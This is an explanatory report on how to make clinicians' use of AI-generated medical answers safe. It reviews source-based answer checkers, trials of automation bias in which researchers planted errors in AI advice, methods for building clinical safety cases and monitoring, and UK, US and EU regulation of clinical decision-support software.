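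The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's hospital summaries spent about two and a half minutes on each judgement. At that pace, two clinicians who each reviewed the same 3,000 claims would need about 250 hours in total. A company that sells to many hospitals could manage this, but it is a lot for a single hospital to repeat after every update.

The developer can reduce the work by setting the strictest limit only for claims that could cause severe harm, but the sample must then contain about 3,000 claims of that kind. The method becomes impractical for much rarer errors, because ruling out a miss rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 claims without an error. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that below a certain rate developers should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur adds that a sample of any size is informative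 only if it resembles the cases the system will handle in use. Three thousand correct verdicts on textbook questions would not show that the checker can handle questions from a hospital ward about patients with several diseases.

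## What clinicians do with a checked answer

When a checker accepts a false claim, the clinician reading the answer is the last person who can stop that claim from affecting the patient. She may also know things that neither the model nor the source contains, such as what the patient told her that morning. The profession expects her to use that knowledge. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors. Under that policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI".

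A visible check can strengthen this safeguard by flagging a doubtful claim and showing the relevant passage beside it. It can also weaken the safeguard, because a busy doctor who sees a row of ticks may assume that nothing is left to check. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### Trust and accuracy

In 2026 Adams and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% when recommendations appeared as separate claims linked to guidelines.

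Such a rise is a benefit only if trust follows accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the links raise trust equally in right and wrong recommendations, clinicians will trust about 67 of the wrong ones instead of 27. The overall percentage could rise just as much if the links raised trust only in the right ones, and clinicians would then trust no more wrong ones than before. The overall percentage alone doesn't show which has happened, and there is some reason to fear that links raise trust in wrong recommendations too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

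*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial comparing trust in two chatbots in uro-oncology, the treatment of cancers such as those of the prostate and bladder. Thirty urologists assessed answers to ten cases from ChatGPT and from UroBot, a chatbot that shows guideline references with a preview of the source text.

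| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more than ChatGPT, so the more accurate chatbot was also the more trusted one. They had good reason to doubt ChatGPT, since 28% of its references did not exist or were out of date and 83% did not name a specific section. But the two chatbots differed in their answers as well as their references, so the trial cannot show how much of the trust came from seeing the sources. The urologists also judged correctness themselves, and a precise reference may have made a recommendation look more correct. Even so, about a quarter of UroBot's recommendations fell short. Whether urologists would have followed those recommendations matters more for safety than which chatbot they preferred on average.

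### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues measured decisions instead of trust. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

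Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Starting point | Good outcome | Physician saw support in at least one passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Physician adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
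| CORA wrong, physician right | Physician keeps her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when a passage seemed to support it, they gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

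A checker is most likely to accept a false claim when it has found a passage that seems to support it. The clinician then sees the same passage and will tend to accept the claim too, which is a problem if the clinician is supposed to catch what the checker misses.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The lower row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support for another answer and to switch, so the passage may have caused only part of the difference. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations did more good than harm. The study used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were less than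 half of the original set. It also hid the names of the guidelines, and doctors might defer more if they saw a respected name.

### Advice with deliberate errors

Two randomised trials tested the effect of wrong advice more directly by planting errors in a model's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the smaller trial, in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions were free of errors for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. Ashoo reports that accuracy was 90% with the error-free suggestions and 76% with the flawed ones.

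Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the suggestions. If the errors affected only those physicians, the 14-point gap between the groups was about 20 points among them (14 ÷ 0.7). The trial had no group that worked without suggestions, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such a course does not make physicians immune to automation bias. Ashoo makes the stronger claim that training made no difference to the bias. Comparing these two groups cannot establish that, because neither was untrained and the bias might have been worse without the course.

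The larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy: a prompt to scrutinise the AI's recommendations. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians were assigned to see the recommendations alone. The rest also saw the prompt, which showed ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation.

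According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a site that republishes a US trial registry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and a program averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 88%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

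The prompt raised physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how many errors the physicians caught. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both.

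A source check may not give a hospital the same gain. The light was based on the opinions of three language models, including the one that had produced the recommendations, rather than on a comparison with a trusted source. Other models may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. Also, half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was often worth heeding. When errors are rarer, most warnings may be false alarms, and doctors may learn to ignore them.

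### Whether clinicians can still verify answers

Ashoo doubts that physicians can reliably do what the licensing boards expect of them, and divides verification into three steps. First, the doctor confirms that a cited source exists and contains the claim. Second, she checks that the model has interpreted the source correctly, including its exclusions and the strength of its evidence. Third, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits the patient. The first step is easy, the second is slow, and few doctors have time for the third. Completing all three involves most of the work that the model was supposed to save.

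Studies of error detection support this doubt. Ashoo describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in information from GPT-4o. 13% of them found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a higher rate for oncology specialists, who found 47.8% of the errors that researchers had inserted into simulated discharge summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. In the dermatology study, the published figures imply that CORA was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time overall, which was no better than CORA alone.

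Others argue that clinical judgement still protects against wrong answers. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced readers may take the explanation as part of the evidence. Walker, in *Medicine Was Never Clean*, argues that clinicians are the right people to judge clinical AI because they have always worked with uncertainty. Lange, quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), warns that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them", and calls human judgement the only durable anchor.

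Lange's warning applies less to a checker with a trusted source, because the doctor can read the passage herself. When passages plainly failed to support an answer, physicians in the dermatology study used them well.

A hospital cannot reasonably count on doctors to look up every claim in every answer. The researchers in Lisbon needed a median of four minutes to answer one clinical question, so looking up all seven claims in a typical answer could take about 28 minutes, longer than many appointments. The hospital can instead ask doctors to compare a claim with a short passage beside it and with what they know about the patient, provided it measures how often they succeed. It should measure trainees separately, since results from experienced doctors may not apply to them.

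### Products that check answers or use vetted content

MDCalc, a company known for its online medical calculators, launched CrossCover in November 2026. Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, describes it as an independent layer between clinicians and the AI tools they use. CrossCover removes details that could identify the patient before a question reaches the AI tool, and its CrossCheck feature compares the answer with established medical evidence. Yesil cautions that CrossCover adds a step to the doctor's work, that it can be no better than the databases it uses, and that accurate checks do not guarantee better patient outcomes.

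An example on MDCalc's blog shows how hard the task is. A 65-year-old man has slipped on ice, hit his head and briefly lost consciousness. A junior doctor reports that he doesn't need a CT scan under the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist for deciding who needs one after a head injury. Her report sounds competent, but the rule counts an age of 65 or over as a high-risk factor. A checker that confirmed only that the rule exists and applies to head injuries would accept her conclusion. To catch the error, the checker must also apply the rule to the man's age.

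Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI combines generative AI with the expert-written content of UpToDate, according to the company's page *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. The answers therefore draw on a source many doctors already trust, but the model can still misstate what the source says, and the familiar name could make those mistakes more persuasive.

Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, has added EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. Unlike a plain verdict, the grade shows how strong the evidence is. Even when the grade is high, the model may have reported the evidence incorrectly, or the evidence may not apply to the patient.

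Companies tend to promote such products by citing the tool's own accuracy. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports on research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which its dose verification tool outperformed general AI models. Even if independent tests confirmed the result, a hospital would still need to know what its doctors do when the tool is wrong.

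### How to display a verdict

A display should show the source passage and not only a tick, because a tick gives the doctor nothing to inspect. The dermatology study shows that physicians can mistake a passage on the right topic for proof, so the display should also highlight the words that settle the claim, such as the number, the group of patients or the condition. If the passage contains no such words, the checker should not return "supported".

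| Claim | Display that encourages acceptance | Display that helps the doctor check |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 30 (supported) | A green tick | The sentence from the drug label with the number 30 highlighted, and the label's date |
| Metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 20 (refuted) | The corrected number, with no sign of a change | Both numbers, with the sentence from the label |
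| This patient's kidney function is stable (unsettled) | No mark | A note that the label has no information about this patient and that the doctor should consult her record |

Unsettled claims need marks as prominent as those on supported ones, so that doctors do not mistake them for claims that passed. The dermatology results suggest that clear marking would work, since doctors who saw no support for a wrong answer kept their own answer 92% of the time. But marking would also lead some doctors to pass over correct answers. When they saw no support for a correct answer, only 34% of the doctors who had been wrong adopted it. A label that explains why support is missing could make this less common.

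The form of an explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A step-by-step format may make it easier to find where an argument fails. If an answer attributes a cough to enalapril, for example, the display could put the date of the first dose, the date the cough began and the conclusion on separate lines.

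Chanda and colleagues suggest testing two more designs: a warning when the search found only weak evidence, and a compulsory check before a doctor changes her answer. The compulsory check would slow her down, so it is better suited to decisions that could cause severe harm than to routine questions.

### Measuring whether clinicians catch errors

Most evaluations focus on the model's accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong.

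A developer can measure how clinicians use checked answers with a simulated test. Clinicians would first record what they would do without help, then see the answer and decide again. The developer should randomly assign them to see the answer with no check, with ticks only, or with passages. The answers should include false claims that the checker accepted in earlier accuracy tests, because these come with the misleading passages that clinicians will see in practice. The developer should then report the share of false claims that clinicians reject, the share of true claims that they reject, and the time they take. The developer can also collect trust ratings, but only as a supplement.

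The number of decisions about wrong answers determines how precise the result is. To estimate a detection rate *p* to within *d* on either side with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

When *p* is near 50%, the test needs about 96 decisions for a margin of error of ten percentage points and about 384 for a margin of five. It needs more if each clinician contributes several decisions, because a careless clinician will tend to miss repeated errors.

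Those numbers are hard to reach at a realistic error rate. If one answer in 50 is wrong, clinicians would have to judge about 4,800 answers to produce 96 decisions about wrong ones. Making half the answers wrong, as Qazi and colleagues did, reduces the total to 192 but may make clinicians unusually alert. A developer could use the higher error rate to compare displays, then test the chosen display for longer at the rate seen on the ward.

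## Building the safety case for clinical use

A doctor may miss half of the errors that reach her, so a hospital needs to know how well the model, the source, the checker and the doctor work together. A safety case combines the evidence on all four into one argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case includes a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim states what is safe, for whom and where. For example, it might state that when doctors in a hospital's diabetes clinics ask the system about drugs for adults with type 2 diabetes, patients suffer no more severe harm than under current practice. "The system gives safe advice" would be too vague to test. The argument breaks the claim into separately testable premises, and the evidence consists of the test results, reviews and records that support each premise.

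The hazard log lists how the system could contribute to harm. Each entry gives the cause, the possible harm, its severity and likelihood, the controls that reduce the risk and the person responsible for them. For example, one entry might be that the checker accepts a wrong eGFR cut-off for metformin. One cause could be a search that returns the wrong passage, and one control could be a fixed table of dose limits. The team keeps adding to the log after launch.

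Most evaluations of medical language models measure accuracy, and a developer might argue from a score of 95% that the model is good enough. That argument leaves out what happens to the patients whose doctors receive the other 5% of answers. A developer who adds a checker can argue instead that the model will make errors, but that the system and its users will catch the dangerous ones before they cause harm. This argument tolerates a less accurate model, but it needs more premises:

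1. Clinicians use the system only for its stated purpose.
2. The source covers the claims that matter for that purpose.
3. The checker catches most of the dangerous errors in claims that the source covers.
4. The checker does not tend to make the same mistakes as the model.
5. When the source does not settle a claim, the system fails safely.
6. Clinicians stay alert to the errors that the checker misses.
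7. Monitoring reveals when any of the other premises stops being true.

### Limits on use and coverage

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, held a workshop on hallucinations in February 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, some participants proposed sorting uses of language models by risk. In "no-go areas", where errors could be severe, a model should never work without human oversight. In "caution zones", such as summarising records, people should supervise it closely. "Safe zones" include administrative support. A developer can use a scheme like this to choose a purpose that leaves clinicians time to check the answers.

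People can still use a tool beyond its written limits. A doctor who gets good answers about diabetes drugs will eventually ask the same tool about a heart drug. The model may then answer from general knowledge learned in training, and its answer may well be correct, which encourages her to ask again. The workshop participants called for clearer guidance on this "function creep". Developers can count the out-of-scope questions the system receives and test whether it declines them.

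The MHRA also tested products with their developers in a pilot programme, the AI Airlock. One of them, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions from NICE guidelines and withholds an answer when it cannot find the information. It gives the model the source text before the model writes, but has no separate check of the answer afterwards. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) shows that its performance depended on which sources it had. The first version had only the NICE guidelines, although many of the test questions were about drugs, and it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions (8.5%). After AutoMedica added data from the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference, a later version failed to answer 5 of 436 (1.1%). The first version also struggled with unfamiliar wording, so the new data may explain only part of the improvement.

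The test questions came from NICE guidance and the Formulary, the same sources that the tool searches. The 1.1% therefore doesn't show how many questions from a ward those sources could answer. A developer has to measure that on real questions. The safety case also needs the share of the model's wrong answers that the source covers, because coverage of correct answers can be higher. If the model errs most often on rare conditions, and the guideline barely covers them, the source may cover 70% of all answers but only 50% of the wrong ones.

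### Dangerous errors

The evidence that checkers catch enough errors is weak. The checker for cancer guidelines caught about half of the false claims on questions outside its tuning set, and the cardiology checker caught an estimated 39%. These figures also count every error equally, so a checker could score well by catching trivial errors while missing wrong doses.

A developer can grade errors with the framework in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). It combines a classification of errors, a procedure for comparing versions of a system and an assessment of the harm that errors could cause. The MHRA, which calls it the CREOLA framework, used it in the Airlock to grade hallucinations as major if they could influence diagnosis or treatment and minor otherwise. For example, a wrong kidney-function threshold for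 metformin would be major, while a wrong approval year for the drug would be minor.

Grading matters because a raw count can mix very different errors. In the main Airlock test, doctors found hallucinations in 23 of 436 GPT-4o answers (5.3%). Twelve of the 23 contained correct information that the source did not support, and seven contained factual errors. Some answers contained more than one type of hallucination.

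Two grades are still too few for a hazard log, since a drug that causes a mild rash and one that causes a fatal bleed would both count as major. A developer could subdivide the major errors with the scale of mild, moderate and severe harm that Wu and colleagues used. Asgari and colleagues designed their framework for medical summaries, so anyone who applies it to treatment advice should first test whether clinicians agree on the grades.

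### Whether the checker repeats the model's mistakes

*JuryProbe* found that having a source to consult reduces shared mistakes. However, the checker is often a language model trained on much the same text as the model it checks, so it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way or accept a familiar falsehood that the source passage contradicts.

The MHRA worked with Philips Healthcare on 4,000 synthetic radiology reports written by a language model. Using one language model to judge another's output raised the concern that the judge would reinforce errors and biases rather than check for them independently. The MHRA calls this risk "circularity" and concludes that the field needs standards for independent validation. CHECK, the system by Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, is an extreme case because the same Llama model answered the questions and judged the answers.

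A developer can test whether the checker shares the model's mistakes by measuring its sensitivity twice, once on planted errors and once on the model's own errors. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the model's own. The safety case should use the 50% figure, because patients will face the model's own errors. A checker from a different model family may narrow the gap, and an ordinary program that looks up dose limits in a table avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what a model has learned.

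### Failing safely

SmartGuideline's five failures in the main test were all cases in which it gave no answer. The MHRA reports that these failures carried no clinical risk, because they gave the doctor nothing to act on. According to the MHRA, workshop participants disagreed with this reasoning and argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially when clinicians don't know it is missing.

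The two views concern different failures. A doctor who gets a blank reply can look elsewhere, but she cannot see that an otherwise good answer has left out a warning. A blank reply can also mislead her about why it is blank. SmartGuideline answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A doctor could reasonably have concluded that the guideline had none. Withholding an answer is safe only if the doctor knows why the system withheld it and has time to find the answer herself.

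The Airlock team also calculated risk scores by multiplying likelihood by severity, following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

| | Highest likelihood score | Highest severity score | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 9 (high) |
| SmartGuideline | 2 | 1 | 2 (low) |

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, so the team scored its hallucinations 1 for likelihood and 1 for severity. But severity should measure how harmful an error would be if it happened, and a wrong dose is equally dangerous from either tool. If SmartGuideline's hallucinations had the same severity score as GPT-4o's, which was 3, its combined risk would be 6. The likelihood is also uncertain, because the true hallucination rate could be as high as 0.7% even with none in 436 answers.

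### Alert clinicians and useful monitoring

Many hazard logs would list clinician review of the answer as a control, but its effectiveness is only assumed unless someone has measured how often clinicians detect hallucinations. The workshop participants pointed out that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users detect them. Physicians in the dermatology study often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

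Another Airlock project shows that clinicians' alertness can fail in ordinary use and that monitoring can detect it. Newton's Tree, which makes software for monitoring medical AI, ran that software at two hospitals and reviewed 180 reports. At one hospital it found a pattern of clinicians relying too much on the AI. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience contributed.

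Monitoring works less well for rare errors. Suppose that 2% of the answers that reach clinicians are wrong, and that a hospital reviews a random 100 each month. It would find about two errors a month on average. An alarm set at six or more errors would rarely go off falsely, but if the error rate doubled to 4%, it would go off in only about one month in five. With 500 reviews a month and an alarm set at 18 or more errors, the alarm would go off in about 70% of months after the same doubling.

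Reports from clinicians can add to these reviews. The MHRA asks general practitioners to report all inaccuracies in AI tools to its Yellow Card scheme, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The MHRA acknowledges that clinicians and manufacturers underuse its reporting systems. Clinicians can only report errors they notice, so a month without reports could mean the AI tool is working well or nobody is checking its answers.

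### Hazards that the check introduces

A checker can cause harm that would not have occurred without it, so it needs its own entries in the hazard log.

| Hazard | How it could harm a patient | Possible control | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | The checker accepts a wrong dose, and the doctor looks at it less carefully than she would have without the check | Show the passage that settles the claim instead of a tick | Errors that clinicians catch with and without the check |
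| Harmful rewriting | The checker rejects a correct dose, and the model replaces it with a wrong one | Flag doses and contraindications for the doctor without rewriting them | Correct claims that rewriting makes false |
| Delay | The doctor waits for a verdict while the patient gets worse, or acts before the verdict arrives | Exclude urgent decisions and set a time limit for the check | Time to a verdict, and how often doctors act first |

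The delay depends on how many steps must run in sequence. The answer about metformin and the contrast scan needed six: writing, splitting, judging, rewriting, judging again and merging. If each took five seconds, the doctor would wait half a minute, which is acceptable in a clinic. If the system sent an unsettled claim to a person who needed four minutes to look it up, it would be too slow for a patient in cardiac arrest.

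Controls can also conflict. Showing the first answer while the check is still running reduces the delay, but the doctor may act on an error before the checker catches it. The hazard log should record which risk the developer chose to accept, and why.

### A worked example

A simple formula estimates how many wrong answers get past both the checker and the clinician:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − coverage × sensitivity) × (1 − clinician detection)

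Coverage is the share of wrong answers that the source can show to be wrong. Sensitivity is the share of those that the checker catches, and clinician detection is the share of the remaining errors that clinicians catch. The formula assumes that nobody acts on an error once the checker has caught it.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. This is close to the rate the MHRA found for GPT-4o, but all the other inputs are invented. The source covers 70% of the 500 wrong answers, or 350. The checker catches 80% of these, or 280, leaving 220 of the 500. Clinicians catch half of those, so 110 errors remain. Without the checker, clinicians would see all 500 and miss 250.

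| Scenario | Coverage | Sensitivity | Clinician detection | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | None | 50% | 250 |
| Check with the original inputs | 70% | 80% | 50% | 110 |
| Wider source | 90% | 80% | 50% | 70 |
| System withholds answers that the source does not cover | 70% | 80% | 50% | 35 |
| Less sensitive checker | 70% | 40% | 50% | 180 |
| Less sensitive checker and less alert clinicians | 70% | 40% | 30% | 252 |
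| Clinicians stop looking for errors | 70% | 80% | 0% | 220 |

Withholding answers leaves the fewest errors but has the largest downside. If the source covers right and wrong answers equally well, the system would withhold 3,000 answers, 2,850 of them correct. The formula does not include harm to patients whose doctors needed those answers.

False reassurance can cancel the benefit of a weak checker. At 40% sensitivity, 360 errors reach clinicians. To do no worse than the 250 uncaught errors without a check, clinicians would have to catch at least 110 of the 360, or about 31%. If their detection rate fell below that because they trusted the check, more errors would get through than before. The general formula for this break-even rate is

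minimum clinician detection = 1 − (1 − detection without the check) ÷ (1 − coverage × sensitivity)

At 80% sensitivity the result is negative, so the check reduces uncaught errors even if clinicians stop looking. This holds whenever coverage multiplied by sensitivity is higher than the clinicians' detection rate without the check. In the example, 0.7 × 0.8 is 56%, just above the clinicians' 50%. The estimates for the cancer and cardiology checkers are nearer to 40% sensitivity than to 80%, so a real hospital may not have this margin.

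Clinicians may also be worst at finding the errors that the checker misses. Of the 220 errors that reach them, 70 are in answers the checker wrongly accepted and 150 are in answers the source did not cover. If clinicians catch half of the 150 but none of the 70, 145 errors remain, compared with 110 if they catch half of all 220.

The formula also leaves out errors that rewriting introduces. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 10% of the 6,650 correct answers that the source covers, or 665. If rewriting makes a fifth of these false, as it did with wrongly flagged claims in the cardiology audit, it adds 133 errors. If clinicians catch half of those, about 67 would remain. The total left after the check would then be about 177 errors, and almost half of the check's benefit would be lost.

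The severity of the errors can change the conclusion even when the total number of uncaught errors stays the same. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors are major. If the checker catches major and minor errors equally well, 22 of the 110 uncaught errors are major. If it catches 50% of covered major errors and 87.5% of covered minor ones, its overall sensitivity is still 80% and 110 errors still go uncaught, but about 33 of them are major. A developer should run the calculation separately for each severity grade.

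A single result also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. With 80% coverage, 90% sensitivity and 60% clinician detection, 56 errors remain. If those values drop to 60%, 40% and 30%, 266 errors remain, more than with no check. If the evidence cannot rule out the lower values, the developer has not yet shown that the check makes patients safer.

### Whether an error rate of 0.3% is safe enough

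Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues infer safety more directly from test results. They compare the 0.3% hallucination rate in their experiment with the rate of drug administration errors, which they put at 5% to 10%, and conclude that CHECK does better than established safety thresholds. They argue that this helps make wide use of language models in clinical practice possible.

The first difficulty is that people make mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, but that rate may not be acceptable. Hospitals work hard to reduce drug errors because they consider the current rate too high. Errors from a new source also add to the existing ones. If a nurse gives 5% of doses incorrectly, a doctor using a chatbot elsewhere in the hospital will not reduce that rate.

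The two rates also count different kinds of error, one in giving drugs and the other in answering questions about clinical trials. A dose given an hour late may count as an administration error but do no harm, while one wrong statement about a drug's benefit could affect every patient the doctor treats with it. Suppose 5% of 10,000 doses involve an error and 1% of those errors cause severe harm, for a total of five severe harms. If 0.3% of 10,000 answers are wrong and a third of those errors cause severe harm, the total would be ten, twice as many despite the lower error rate.

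The 0.3% figure is a poor estimate of the rate in a hospital, because the model could copy its answers from the text that the judge used. It also represents only four or five of 1,500 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.8% even under the same conditions.

A comparison with human error could still be useful if it covered the same task. A developer could give doctors real questions, let half of the doctors use the checked system and the other half use their usual references, and count the severe errors in each group's decisions. This would also capture the benefit of answers that doctors would not have found otherwise. The workshop participants suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the rate afterwards. Setting the limit first prevents a developer from choosing a generous comparison after seeing the results. A separate limit for each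 grade of severity would be more informative.

### What regulators require

England has two safety standards for health software. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. This division suits a source check because the manufacturer can test the checker's sensitivity and the quality of the source, but only the hospital can find out what its doctors ask, how often they catch errors and whether someone loads updates on time. A hospital that relies only on the manufacturer's safety case would have no evidence on those last three points.

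The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. Participants in the review's focus groups identified AI governance as a critical gap and asked for stronger monitoring after launch. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until new versions appear, developers have to decide for themselves how to treat hallucinations in a hazard log.

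If the software counts as a medical device, UK device law also requires that its benefits outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and that manufacturers reduce those risks mainly through design. The Airlock pilot led to a recommendation that MHRA guidance encourage safety measures such as retrieval-augmented generation. It also found that separate legal requirements on accurate health records apply to an answer, including a checked summary, once it enters the patient's record. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on work that ended in March 2026, still describes existing frameworks as not built for the questions that AI raises.

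In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. Current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that gives recommendations to patients is still regulated as a device.

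The condition about independent review is the most relevant to a source check. The FDA recommends that developers identify the sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. It also recommends that they show how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and point out missing information. Showing the relevant passage would help to meet this condition, but showing only a tick would not. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A system also remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

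Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). In January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to offer a tool that gives one checked answer, but that format also gives doctors the least to compare.

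Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The trials in which physicians received deliberately flawed advice now provide more direct evidence. A more serious weakness is that the FDA's criterion is whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, not how often professionals notice that a recommendation is wrong. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but a tool could fall outside device regulation without anyone measuring how often clinicians notice its errors. Its developer would still need that measurement for a safety case.

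In the European Union, both medical device law and the AI Act apply. Software counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that examines devices before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* lists decision-support software as an example. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Medical device law still applies in the meantime.

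According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the high-risk duties include continuous monitoring and a design that lets people oversee the system. For a source check, the oversight duty is a reason to show clinicians the passage and let them override the verdict. Manufacturers can build the new controls into the quality system and technical documents they already keep for device law, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026). One hazard log could therefore serve both laws.

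Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk under this route unless a notified body assesses them. A hospital that builds its own checker could therefore have fewer duties under the AI Act than a company selling the same software, although its patients would face the same errors. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only assists users does not automatically count as one if its failure would create no health or safety risk. A developer could not easily rely on this for a source checker, because the checker is there to catch dangerous answers and its failure could let one through.
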